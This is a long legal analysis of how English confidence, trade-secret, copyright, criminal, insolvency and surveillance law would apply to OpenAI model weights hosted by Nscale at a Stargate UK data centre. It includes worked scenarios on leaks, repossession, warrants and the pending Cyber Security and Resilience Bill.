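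The law of confidence protects information without treating it as property. Under *Coco v Clark* (1969), a claimant normally has to show that the information was confidential, that the other party received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it confidential, and that the other party used it without permission, to the claimant's detriment. OpenAI's unpublished weights would easily meet the first condition, and a hosting contract would meet the second. Copying the weights or running the model for someone else would meet the third.

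Lord Hoffmann also dealt with this area of law in a case the Lords heard together with OBG's. The magazine *OK!* had paid £1 million for exclusive photographs of the wedding of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones. A photographer got in uninvited and sold his pictures to a rival, *Hello!*. *Hello!* had made no promise, but it knew about the exclusive deal, and the trial judge found that it had "kept their eyes shut" to how the pictures were taken. It had to pay *OK!* about £1.03 million. Lord Hoffmann considered it enough that the pictures had commercial value and that the couple had sufficient control over them to impose a duty of confidence.

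Applied to weights, that reasoning means the duty can bind people outside the hosting contract, such as a rival that buys a stolen copy or a lender that finds one on a drive, once they know or ought to know that the weights are secret.

*Hello!* also argued that the photographer was free to publish under the law of New York, where the wedding took place. Lord Hoffmann replied that English law determined whether a duty of confidence could prevent publication in England. A contract with Nscale might have been under New York law, like CoreWeave's, but an English court could probably still have acted to stop a leak in England.

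The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018 add a definition and some specific remedies. Information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it or have easy access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

#### Reasonable steps at someone else's site

Giving weights to a host would not in itself have failed the third part of this test. Companies often share secrets with suppliers, and the information remains secret if the supplier has a duty to keep it confidential. But what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. A confidentiality clause might be enough for a price list, but a judge would expect much more for a model that was very expensive to train and that foreign intelligence agencies might want.

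The safeguards for a hosted site would therefore have been useful as evidence as well as protection. OpenAI would have had a strong case if it alone held the keys and could produce a log of every visit to the server hall, and a weaker one if Nscale's staff shared an administrator account or Nscale ran the system that held the keys. Failing to use confidential computing would probably not have defeated its case by itself, particularly if the hardware on offer didn't support it.

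If the weights had not met the definition of a trade secret, OpenAI could still have sued for breach of confidence, an older action that does not separately require reasonable steps to keep information secret. But if OpenAI had been careless with the weights, it would have been harder to show that Nscale's staff knew they had a duty of confidence.

#### After a leak

Lord Hoffmann accepted that there is no point in the law of confidence protecting information as a secret once it is in the public domain. If someone posted the weights online and thousands of people downloaded them, OpenAI could still sue the person responsible, but would have little hope of using confidence against everyone else.

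### Whether copyright protects the weights

Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy. Lord Hoffmann made this point when he said that *OK!* would have to rely on copyright to stop others from reproducing photographs it had already published. OpenAI would also have to rely on copyright after a leak, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights.

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects original literary works, which include computer programs and some tables and compilations. The software that runs a model is clearly a program, but the weights are only numbers that it uses. To be original, a work has to be its author's own intellectual creation, and OpenAI's engineers did not choose any of the numbers, which come from an automated process. OpenAI could argue that the weights still reflect its engineers' creative decisions, because they chose the model's design, training data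 and training method.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court described an image model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". A defendant could quote this remark, which makes human authorship of weights harder to argue. It is not a ruling on who might own copyright in them, because she was deciding whether the weights copied other people's photographs.

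OpenAI could fall back on an unusual British rule that gives 50 years of protection to works a computer generates without a human author. The rule treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, and for weights that would presumably be OpenAI. But lawyers disagree about how such a work can be original if nobody created it, and in December 2024 the government began consulting on abolishing the rule.

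The separate right that protects investment in databases would probably not help, because since Brexit it has been available only to makers with a sufficient connection to the United Kingdom. An American company training a model in America would struggle to show that connection.

### When copying weights is a crime

Copying weights is not theft in English law. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student got hold of an exam paper in advance, intending to return it after reading it. The court held that he had not stolen the information, because confidential information was not property under the Theft Act. Other offences would apply, depending on how someone made the copy and for whom.

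| Offence | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, Theft Act 1968 | Someone dishonestly took the drive itself, meaning to deprive its owner of it permanently | 7 years |
| Unauthorised access, Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1 | Someone used a computer to get at the weights, knowing that they had no authority | 2 years |
| Unauthorised access with further intent, section 2 of the same Act | The same, with the aim of committing another serious offence, such as fraud | 5 years |
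| Obtaining or disclosing a trade secret, National Security Act 2023, section 2 | Someone copied, kept or disclosed the weights for a foreign power or to benefit one, and knew or should have known that they had no authority | 14 years |

The Computer Misuse Act is the law most likely to apply to a technician. Nscale's staff would have had permission to log in to the machines, so a defendant might argue that his access was authorised. The House of Lords ruled out much of that defence in 1999, when it held that permission for one kind of access doesn't cover another. The case concerned an American Express employee who was allowed to view some customers' accounts but looked at others. A contract that lets engineers maintain a server but forbids them to read its data would therefore help a prosecutor too, especially if Nscale had passed the rule on to its staff.

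The Act would still apply to a technician who took a drive home and read it there, because they would be using a computer to access the data without authority.

The trade secrets offence in section 2 of the National Security Act is broader than the 2018 Regulations in that it covers information someone could reasonably be expected to protect, whether or not they did. Poor security at Cobalt Park would therefore not have been a defence. But the offence is much narrower in whom it covers, because selling the weights to an ordinary competitor would not be an offence under section 2 unless the seller was acting for a foreign state or meant to benefit one.

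### The copyright risk of bringing a model into Britain

Copyright could also have worked against OpenAI. British copyright law restricts what people do in Britain with infringing copies made elsewhere, although it doesn't cover copying that takes place in America. Under the 1988 Act, importing such a copy for business purposes (section 22) or possessing one in the course of a business (section 23) is an infringement. Both rules apply only to someone who knows, or has reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright (section 27).

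Getty Images, the photo agency, relied on these sections against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It argued instead that the weights were an infringing copy, since making them had involved copying its photographs.

#### What the High Court decided

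Getty won the first of two points of law on 4 November 2025, when Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that only a physical object could be an "article". Her reason was that copying under the Act includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". A file in cloud storage can therefore be an infringing copy, and so an article.

Getty lost on the second point, so this part of its case failed. The judge held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some stage. She drew on a 2004 case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs. One expert pointed out that a dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much as the weights, which took up 3.44 gigabytes.

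The judge also made findings of fact in case she was wrong about the law, and these are relevant to Stargate UK. People in Britain had downloaded some versions of Stable Diffusion, which she treated as importing them. Others used it through the DreamStudio service, which ran on servers abroad. No copy of the model reached Britain that way, so DreamStudio's users and operator could not infringe under these sections, whatever "infringing copy" meant.

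ChatGPT is in the same legal position as DreamStudio when OpenAI serves British users from abroad. If OpenAI had kept a copy of the weights at Cobalt Park, it would have lost the defence that they are held outside the UK.

Whether an article can be intangible would have mattered less on Tyneside than it did for downloads, because a data centre's drives and memory chips are physical objects. The risk would have depended almost entirely on what counts as an infringing copy.

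#### Memorised works and the appeal

The ruling leaves open what would follow if a model had memorised a claimant's images, meaning that it could produce nearly identical ones. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion could do this with some images it had trained on, but Getty did not claim that these included Getty's photographs, so the judge did not need to decide the question.

Language models can also memorise text. A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society, and held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models counted as copies. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, raises the possibility that English and foreign courts will diverge. The two decisions may be consistent, since the Munich court had evidence of memorised works and the English court did not.

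If a British court took the Munich view, loading the weights onto a server at Cobalt Park would itself be an act of copying in Britain. OpenAI would then be liable for direct infringement, which doesn't require a claimant to prove knowledge.

Getty's appeal could widen the risk. On 16 December 2025, in a short High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal on every ground it had proposed. She thought the appeal had a real prospect of success and might have far-reaching effects on AI models and on software generally. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week. No decision had come to light by early December 2026, so the High Court judgment under appeal remains the best guide.

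#### Whether Nscale could be liable too

| Position | OpenAI | The company holding the servers |
|---|---|---|
| The High Court's ruling stands, and the weights contain no memorised works | Not liable under sections 22 and 23 | Not liable |
| The ruling stands, but the weights contain memorised works | Probably liable for copying the works in Britain, and for importing them if it knew | Liable for possessing them if it knew or had reason to believe that they infringed |
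| The Court of Appeal accepts Getty's argument | Liable for importing any model whose training would have infringed in Britain, if it knew | Liable for possessing one, on the same condition |

In the last two rows, Nscale's exposure would depend on the meaning of "possesses". Stability cited *Your Response* to argue that nobody can possess information. The High Court replied that the Court of Appeal had not been considering the Copyright Act in that case. Nscale could therefore be treated as possessing the weights if a photographer or publisher sued it for copyright infringement, but not if it tried to withhold them until OpenAI paid its bill.

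Nscale could have said that it knew nothing about how OpenAI trained its models, but that would have been harder after a rights holder wrote to it. The judge listed a letter of claim among the evidence that Stability had reason to know what was in its training data. A host also has a defence under the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002 if it merely stores a customer's information, doesn't know that the information is unlawful and acts quickly when it finds out. For Nscale, acting quickly would have meant taking down the model. That could have put it in breach of its contract with OpenAI, so it would have wanted OpenAI to cover its losses.

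A rights holder could also ask the court to order anyone with an infringing copy in their possession, custody or control in the course of a business to hand it over. So if the weights were an infringing copy, a publisher might have been able to obtain Nscale's drives this way, even though OpenAI could not demand them.

### Four cases

None of the following has happened. In each case, Nscale owns or finances the servers at Cobalt Park, OpenAI rents them, and the contract forbids Nscale from reading or keeping the weights.

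#### Nscale enters administration

An administrator would take control of Nscale's property, including its servers, and could sell the servers. That property would not include OpenAI's confidential information, so the administrator could not sell the model.

The Insolvency Act 1986 freezes most action against a company in administration. Secured lenders can't seize its property, finance companies can't collect equipment they leased to it, and landlords can't lock it out, unless the administrator or the court agrees. This would have helped OpenAI at first, because the machines would have stayed in place. But the freeze also covers lawsuits, so OpenAI would have needed permission to sue for deletion of its weights. A court would probably have given it, since erasing some drives would have cost the other creditors almost nothing.

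The administrator could also have stopped providing the service. OpenAI would then have had a claim for damages, but as an unsecured creditor, ranking behind the lenders. It would have had more influence as a customer, because an administrator trying to keep a business alive needs income. OpenAI could have offered to keep paying on condition that the administrator confirmed the security rules in writing and wiped the drives before any sale.

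#### A lender repossesses the GPUs

If Nscale missed its loan payments but was not in administration, the lender could enforce its security over the equipment. OpenAI's use of the machines would not have given it grounds to object, because a services contract gives a customer no rights in them. Cutting the power would erase the weights in GPU memory but not those on the drives.

In administration, the lender would need permission to enforce its rights, and the leading case, *Re Atlantic Computer Systems* (1992), suggests that the lender might well get it. In that case, a company had leased computers from finance companies and sublet them to customers. The Court of Appeal allowed the finance companies to enforce their rights and said that judges should give great weight to a lender's or owner's property rights. OpenAI would have had no such rights to weigh against the lender's.

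OpenAI's remedy would have been a claim for breach of confidence. In that position, it should write to the lender at once, because the letter would make it very hard for the lender to say later that it didn't know what was on the drives. If the lender refused to wipe them, OpenAI could apply for an urgent injunction to stop it reading or selling them. After a full hearing, a court can use the 2018 Regulations to order the destruction or handover of any object or file that contains a trade secret, if someone has unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed the secret or threatens to.

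An injunction could be expensive, because OpenAI would normally have to promise to compensate the lender if the court later decided that it should not have granted the order. If the £510 million of equipment for the first 8,000 GPUs lost its value evenly over five years, each month's delay in selling it would cost about £8.5 million. Paying a contractor to wipe or replace the drives would be much cheaper for both sides.

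#### The site owner re-enters for unpaid rent

A commercial lease usually lets the landlord end it if the rent is late. The landlord can do this by changing the locks, without going to court or serving the formal notice that most other breaches require. This is harder at a data centre because someone is usually there at night, and the Criminal Law Act 1977 makes it an offence to use or threaten violence to get into a building when a person inside objects.

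The missed payment might have been another company's. If the tenant above Stellium at DC1 lost its lease, Stellium's sub-lease would normally end too, along with any lease Stellium had granted to Nscale.

Courts usually restore a lease if the tenant pays the arrears and costs. A subtenant can also apply for this. With only a services contract, OpenAI almost certainly could not, though it could have lent Nscale the money.

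The servers would still belong to Nscale or its lender, not the landlord. Under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, the landlord could sell them only after giving notice and time to collect them. OpenAI should use that time to tell the landlord about the weights and ask for supervised access to wipe the drives. If the landlord refused and threatened to sell the drives unwiped, OpenAI could seek an injunction. It would be in a stronger position if it had bought the drives, because it could then demand them as its own property.

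#### An employee copies the weights

Speed would matter most. Without warning the employee, OpenAI could ask a judge for an injunction against using or passing on the weights and for a search order, which would require him to let a supervising solicitor and OpenAI's lawyers look for copies at his home. It could also go to the police, who can arrest him and seize his devices. The Computer Misuse Act would cover most ways of copying the weights, and the National Security Act would apply if he was working for a foreign state.

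A technician could pay very little in damages, so OpenAI would seek them from Nscale. Employers are often liable for wrongs that their staff commit at work, but this rule might not help OpenAI. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had published the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a vendetta and not doing his job. Nscale could argue much the same about a technician who copied a model to sell it.

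OpenAI's better claim against Nscale would be that it breached their contract by failing to prevent the copying. The value of that claim would depend on the contract's liability cap and on whether Nscale could pay. If a rival had bought the copy, OpenAI could also sue the rival, which could probably afford both the damages and a good defence.

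## British state powers over the site operator and OpenAI

British intelligence agencies could probably have obtained a warrant to copy OpenAI's weights from a server at Cobalt Park. No Act mentions model weights, but the main surveillance law covers "any other information" on a machine. The agencies would have got much less from Nscale if OpenAI alone held the keys. Ministers can also block some sales of companies, sites and technology. A bill that was close to passing Parliament in early December 2026 would regulate the data centre's security.

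| Power | Whom it binds | What it can demand | Are weights within the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment interference warrant, Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Telecommunications operators, who must help the agency that holds the warrant | Help in getting data out of equipment | Yes, as "any other information" |
| Technical capability notice, same Act | Telecommunications operators | A lasting ability to help with later warrants | Partly. It can cover encryption on any data, but it doesn't make anyone hand data over |
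| Key notice, Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 | Anyone who has the key | A readable copy or, in special cases, the key | Yes, if the authorities have the encrypted weights or are likely to get them |
| Production order or search warrant, Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 | Whoever has the material or occupies the premises | Evidence of an offence | Yes, but only as evidence |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | The parties to a sale, lease or licence | Conditions, a block or a reversal | Yes, as "ideas, information or techniques" |
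| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Data centre operators and some of their suppliers | Security measures, incident reports and inspections | Only indirectly |

### Who counts as a telecommunications operator

The Investigatory Powers Act puts several duties on a "telecommunications operator", a term that covers far more than phone companies. It includes anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the United Kingdom, and anyone who controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the country. Under the Act, a communication can pass "between a person and a thing", which fairly describes a question to ChatGPT.

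OpenAI is almost certainly an operator, because it offers ChatGPT to people in Britain. Nscale probably would have been one too, since it would have run the servers and at least part of the network. The definition of a service extends to the "creation, management or storage of communications", and a server that receives questions and generates replies does some of each, though Nscale could have argued that its machines existed to compute and not to transmit. A landlord that let only an empty building would not be an operator.

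The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 closed a possible gap by widening the definition of an operator to include a company that controls a system entirely abroad, if another company uses that system to serve people in Britain. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the Act by having one company sign up British customers while another ran the servers from America.

### Warrants to take data from a machine

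An equipment interference warrant lets an intelligence agency or police force hack or otherwise tamper with a device to get data from it. The warrant can cover equipment in a particular location, so it could specify one server hall at Cobalt Park. It can be used to obtain "any other information", a phrase wide enough to cover model weights on a drive or in a GPU's memory.

Before an agency can get a warrant, a Secretary of State must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, usually for national security or to prevent or detect serious crime. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then review and approve that decision.

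The agency can carry out the warrant without the operator knowing. If it wants help, it can serve the warrant on the operator, which must take any reasonably practicable steps the agency specifies. A court can enforce this duty by injunction, but only against a person in the United Kingdom. That would include Nscale, a British company, whereas OpenAI's American parent could more easily refuse.

An operator that receives a warrant must keep it secret, including its existence and what the agency has asked for. Anyone who reveals it without permission can go to prison for up to five years. The law allows disclosure for taking legal advice and for talking to the bodies that oversee surveillance, but not for warning a customer. A contract requiring Nscale to tell OpenAI about government demands would not have overridden this duty of secrecy.

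### Capability notices

A technical capability notice requires an operator to build or keep the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself require the operator to hand over data. The Home Secretary issues it after consulting the operator, again with a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

The notice can require an operator to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator". At a hosted site, Nscale might have had to remove disk encryption that it had applied itself. It would not have had to remove encryption that OpenAI applied in America before sending the files, because OpenAI would have done that on its own behalf. To have that encryption removed, the Home Secretary would have had to serve a notice on OpenAI.

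The 2024 Act strengthened these notices. An operator can ask for a review, but during the review it cannot make changes that would reduce its existing ability to help. Ministers can also require an operator to tell them in advance about certain changes to its service. If Nscale had been under this duty, it might have had to warn the Home Office before it switched on confidential computing.

### The notice served on Apple

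Apple's dispute with the Home Office is the best-known test of these notices. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. The order reportedly covered users worldwide and concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user has the keys to most of their stored data. Apple didn't have those keys and couldn't hand over readable copies, so the government wanted it to change the system.

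Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users two weeks later. It also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused and published the names of the parties and the general nature of the claim. The tribunal did not confirm that the press reports were accurate, and neither side had confirmed or denied them.

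In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which she said would have affected Americans' data. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. The tribunal was due to hear challenges to these powers in early 2026 and may have ruled since.

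The dispute with Apple is good evidence that ministers will use these notices against an American company, but weaker evidence that they could force one to comply. Apple withdrew a feature in Britain and is not known to have built what the government wanted. Despite the secrecy rules, the notice became public within a few weeks because it was leaked. Apple is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, and a notice served on Nscale might have stayed secret for years.

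OpenAI would have been able to withdraw its model from Cobalt Park and destroy the keys, leaving nothing useful on the site. Apple had no equivalent option, because withdrawing its encryption setting made British users' data easier for the authorities to get.

### Demands for keys

Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers data that the authorities have obtained lawfully, or are likely to obtain, but can't read. Section 49 lets them serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believe has the key. They usually need a judge's permission or, in intelligence cases, a minister's. A key is "any key, code, password, algorithm or other data" that gives access to the information or helps to make it readable.

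The recipient of a notice can normally provide a readable copy instead of the key. That option would do little to protect OpenAI, since the readable copy would be the weights. Refusing to comply is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, or five in a national security case. The notice can also require secrecy, and breaking that requirement carries a sentence of up to five years.

Nobody has to produce a key they don't possess. Possession includes having an "immediate right of access" to the key or control over someone who holds it. If Nscale ran the key-management system, it would have the key. If OpenAI ran the system from America, Nscale would have neither the key nor any right to get it. OpenAI's London subsidiary might be in the same position, because a subsidiary doesn't control its parent.

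With confidential computing, a model's key is held during loading in protected memory that Nscale can't read, on a server that Nscale owns. A prosecutor could argue that Nscale possesses the key, though Nscale would have a good defence that disclosing it was not reasonably practicable. The Act also exempts keys used only for electronic signatures, which probably protects the signing keys inside the GPUs, on which attestation depends.

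### Police search and seizure

The police could seize servers or drives from Cobalt Park as evidence of a crime, such as a technician's theft of the weights. But a magistrate's ordinary search warrant would often not be enough. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, business material that someone holds under a promise of confidence is "special procedure material". OpenAI's weights on Nscale's servers would qualify because the hosting contract would contain such a promise.

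For this kind of material, the police normally apply to a circuit judge for a production order, which gives the holder seven days to hand the material over unless the judge sets another period. Nscale would usually receive notice of the application and could oppose it. OpenAI would have no automatic right to notice, but the procedure doesn't generally ban Nscale from telling it. Nscale would have to avoid obstructing the investigation, particularly if the suspect worked for OpenAI. A judge can issue a search warrant instead if notice might seriously harm the investigation.

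The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 lets officers take a whole device away and sort through it elsewhere if they can't separate the relevant data on the spot. Unplugging a server would erase the weights in its memory, leaving encrypted files on the drives that officers would need a section 49 notice to read.

The police can't keep an original if a copy would do, which helps most businesses because they want their equipment back. But for OpenAI, an unencrypted copy in a police evidence store could be worse than losing a server, because the protections at Cobalt Park wouldn't cover the copy.

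### Whether the surveillance powers really cover weights

The argument that model weights count as "information" rests mostly on the wording of the 2016 Act. Parliament chose general terms so that the Act would keep up with technology, and it is hard to think of an ordinary meaning of "information" that excludes a file of numbers. The warrant doesn't depend on anyone owning the weights, so it doesn't help OpenAI that English law does not treat information as goods.

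The opposing argument is that most of the Act concerns communications and the people who send them, and a model's weights are neither. Judges also expect clear words before they accept that Parliament has overridden basic rights. In 2021 the High Court relied on that principle to reject broad "general warrants" under an older intelligence statute, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International. But a warrant for named servers in one hall would be much more specific, so the decision would be of limited help to OpenAI.

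*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British AI law. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. This might mean that ministers can't simply demand a model, but the committee was writing about safety testing, and a warrant isn't available for routine tests.

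The wording argument is the stronger of the two. OpenAI's best defence would be that a particular warrant was unnecessary or disproportionate. Authorities have to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and they can often learn what they want about a model by asking it questions. A warrant would be easiest to justify if the weights themselves were evidence, for example because a foreign agent had tampered with them, and very hard to justify if the government just wanted to use the model without paying for it.

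### The same demand served on each company

Suppose MI5 suspects that an OpenAI employee working for a foreign state has hidden a malicious instruction in the copy of the model at Cobalt Park. MI5 obtains an equipment interference warrant for a copy of the weights. It would rather serve Nscale, since serving OpenAI might alert the suspect.

| Who controls the keys | What Nscale could provide | What OpenAI could provide |
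|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with confidential computing on | Encrypted files, and access to the building | A readable copy |
| OpenAI, with confidential computing off | Encrypted files, and probably a readable copy from a running server's memory | A readable copy |
| Nscale | A readable copy | A readable copy |

With confidential computing on, Nscale could obey the warrant fully and still give MI5 nothing it could read. MI5 might then send its own specialists to attack the hardware. Chip makers don't promise that their products will withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and an intelligence agency has better resources for one than almost any thief. Changing the firmware would be harder to hide, because the server would fail OpenAI's next check.

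Nscale could not tell OpenAI about any of this, but OpenAI might notice an MI5 visit if it compared the door records with the repair tickets. The visit would look much like a break-in, and Nscale would have to leave it unexplained or get MI5's permission to say something. OpenAI's security team might respond by shutting down the servers, without knowing there was a warrant.

If the hardware attack failed, MI5 could serve a section 49 notice on OpenAI for the key. At least a few people at OpenAI would then have to know about the investigation. By controlling the keys, OpenAI could therefore end up having to answer a demand it would otherwise never have heard about.

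OpenAI could comply in every row of the table, because it has its own copy of the weights in America. It could not tell Nscale about the warrant without permission. But a British court can't order the American parent to help with this kind of warrant, and the London staff may have no access to the weights. MI5 would probably need OpenAI to cooperate voluntarily, which it might well do if it also wanted to find a foreign agent. OpenAI is subject to US law wherever its servers are, so an American court could also order it to produce data it controls in Britain.

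### Sales of Nscale, the site or the weights

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can "call in" a deal for review if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security, whether or not the buyer is foreign. They can call in a purchase that takes a buyer above 25%, 50% or 75% of a company's shares or votes, or a smaller one that gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. In 17 sensitive sectors, a buyer that crosses one of the percentage thresholds must get approval first, or the deal is void. The sectors include artificial intelligence and data infrastructure, but the rules define both narrowly, so Nscale would not necessarily fall within either.

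Nvidia's convertible financing for Nscale is the sort of stake this could catch, long before it triggered a change-of-control clause like CoreWeave's.

The Act also covers assets, including land, so ministers could review a sale of DC2 or DC3. If OpenAI had taken a lease at Cobalt Park, they could in principle have reviewed that too, because a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it. However, the government expects to call in acquisitions of assets much less often than acquisitions of companies.

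Model weights fit this Act better than they fit the others. The assets it covers include "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, and its examples include trade secrets, algorithms and software. An asset abroad still counts if someone uses it to supply people in the United Kingdom, as OpenAI does with its weights. A sale of the weights or an exclusive licence to use them could therefore be reviewable, wherever OpenAI signed the deal.

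In July 2022, ministers used the power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The deal did not involve the sale of a company, and the university would have kept the technology.

Putting a copy of the weights on Nscale's servers would probably not be a reviewable deal if the contract barred Nscale from using them. This is less certain for a managed cloud service, because Nscale would then have had a right to run the model. Theft of the weights is not reviewable under this Act, because the thief acquires no right to them.

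After a review, ministers can block a deal, reverse it or impose conditions that are necessary and proportionate. For a sale of Nscale, they might require separate control of the server hall, security clearance for some staff or a ban on giving the new owner administrator access. They generally have six months to call in a deal for review after learning of it, and can't do so more than five years after it happened. Neither limit protects a buyer that skipped a compulsory notification in the same way. A company that breaks an order can be fined up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The government publishes a notice of each final order, so a customer would normally find out about an order, but not about a surveillance warrant.

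### Security duties on data centres

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside sectors such as energy and water. The status brings more government attention and support during an emergency, but few legal duties. According to the government's policy paper *Data centres*, last updated in March 2026, data centres still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

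The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create some state powers by amending the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. It measures a data centre by its "rated IT load", the most power available to its computing equipment. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, sets the threshold at 1 megawatt for a data centre that serves other organisations and 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data centre, which exists solely to provide IT for the business that owns or manages it.

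The first phase of Stargate UK would have met both thresholds. Only computing load counts towards them, and computing would account for about 14 of the phase's estimated 17 megawatts, or 1.75 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, about 570 GPUs would reach the lower threshold and about 5,700 would reach the higher one.

The number of GPUs might not matter, because the test applies to the whole data centre and not to one customer's share. DC1 already has about 8 megawatts for customers' equipment, so even a customer with a single rack there would be in a regulated building.

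If OpenAI ran the buildings solely for itself, splitting the project into 7 megawatts in DC2 and 7 in DC3 could keep each building below the enterprise threshold. But the bill counts a group of structures as one structure, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, could probably add them together. Ofcom could also say that a building serving ChatGPT's users isn't solely for OpenAI's own business, in which case the threshold would be 1 megawatt.

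#### Which company would have the duties

The duties of a data centre operator fall on whoever provides the building, power, cooling and physical security. That would be Stellium if Nscale rented a finished hall in DC1, or Nscale if it took an empty shell and fitted it out.

Even as a tenant in someone else's hall, Nscale might come under the bill as a managed service provider, because it would look after IT systems for a customer, or as a cloud provider. Dedicated servers fit the cloud definition less well, since it refers to a shareable pool of computers that customers can use on demand. The Information Commission would regulate Nscale in either role.

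Ofcom would regulate the data centre itself. The bill originally made Ofcom and the technology secretary joint regulators, but a minister proposed leaving the job to Ofcom alone (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the government had disbanded the technology department by July.

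An operator would have to manage its security risks and report serious incidents, including near misses. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a fuller report. The operator would then have to tell customers likely to have been harmed. This customer notice would have helped OpenAI if its contract had a weak breach clause, but not in every arrangement. If Stellium ran the building, its customer would be Nscale, so Stellium might not have to tell OpenAI directly.

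Ofcom could enter the premises, interview staff and demand information. Later regulations could also let inspectors seize "documents, information or other things" relevant to their work. A drive containing weights might qualify, but inspectors would have little reason to read the weights because they would learn more about security from the access logs. The maximum fine under those regulations would be £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. At the rate Nscale earned revenue in the first nine months of 2026, 10% of its annual turnover would be about $41 million.

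The bill exempts commercial data centre services provided on the government's behalf, to the extent that they handle material classified as secret or top secret. OpenAI intended Stargate UK partly for national security customers, so a hall reserved for that work could have been outside Ofcom's rules, though presumably it would have faced stricter government ones.

#### National security directions and AI developers

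Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. Companies would have to put these directions ahead of their other duties under the regime, and some directions could be secret. In August 2026 the government proposed broader wording that refers to "a risk to national security interests" and not only to threats to computer systems, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments. It also proposed a clause on "vendor-related directions", which would presumably let ministers restrict equipment or services from a particular supplier.

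OpenAI might also come under the bill directly. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government added a clause that would let the authorities inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Smith argues that a developer could become a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. Her article is an opinion piece and she opposes the clause, but if she is right, the government could regulate OpenAI even if it never put a server in Britain. The power to test a model would not necessarily let the government take its weights.

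*Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP proposed at the Commons report stage, went further. It sought to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency. The government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), its reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still run it elsewhere.

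That objection is weaker for a site like Cobalt Park if the emergency is local, such as an attacker copying the weights from its servers. Ministers might then have to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary emergency regulations, including ones that requisition or confiscate property. They could use it only if the emergency threatened serious damage and existing law might not be enough. These powers are probably the closest Britain comes to a legal right to take over privately owned AI servers, and they apply whether or not the servers have been called sovereign.

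#### The bill in December 2026

The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the Commons first passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's official list of its stages, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

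If the bill became law, data centre operators would have to comply only once the government had brought the rules into force through secondary legislation. An operator would then have three months from its designation to give Ofcom its basic details. If Stargate UK had started on time in early 2026, its first GPUs would have been running for most of a year with none of the new data centre duties in force.
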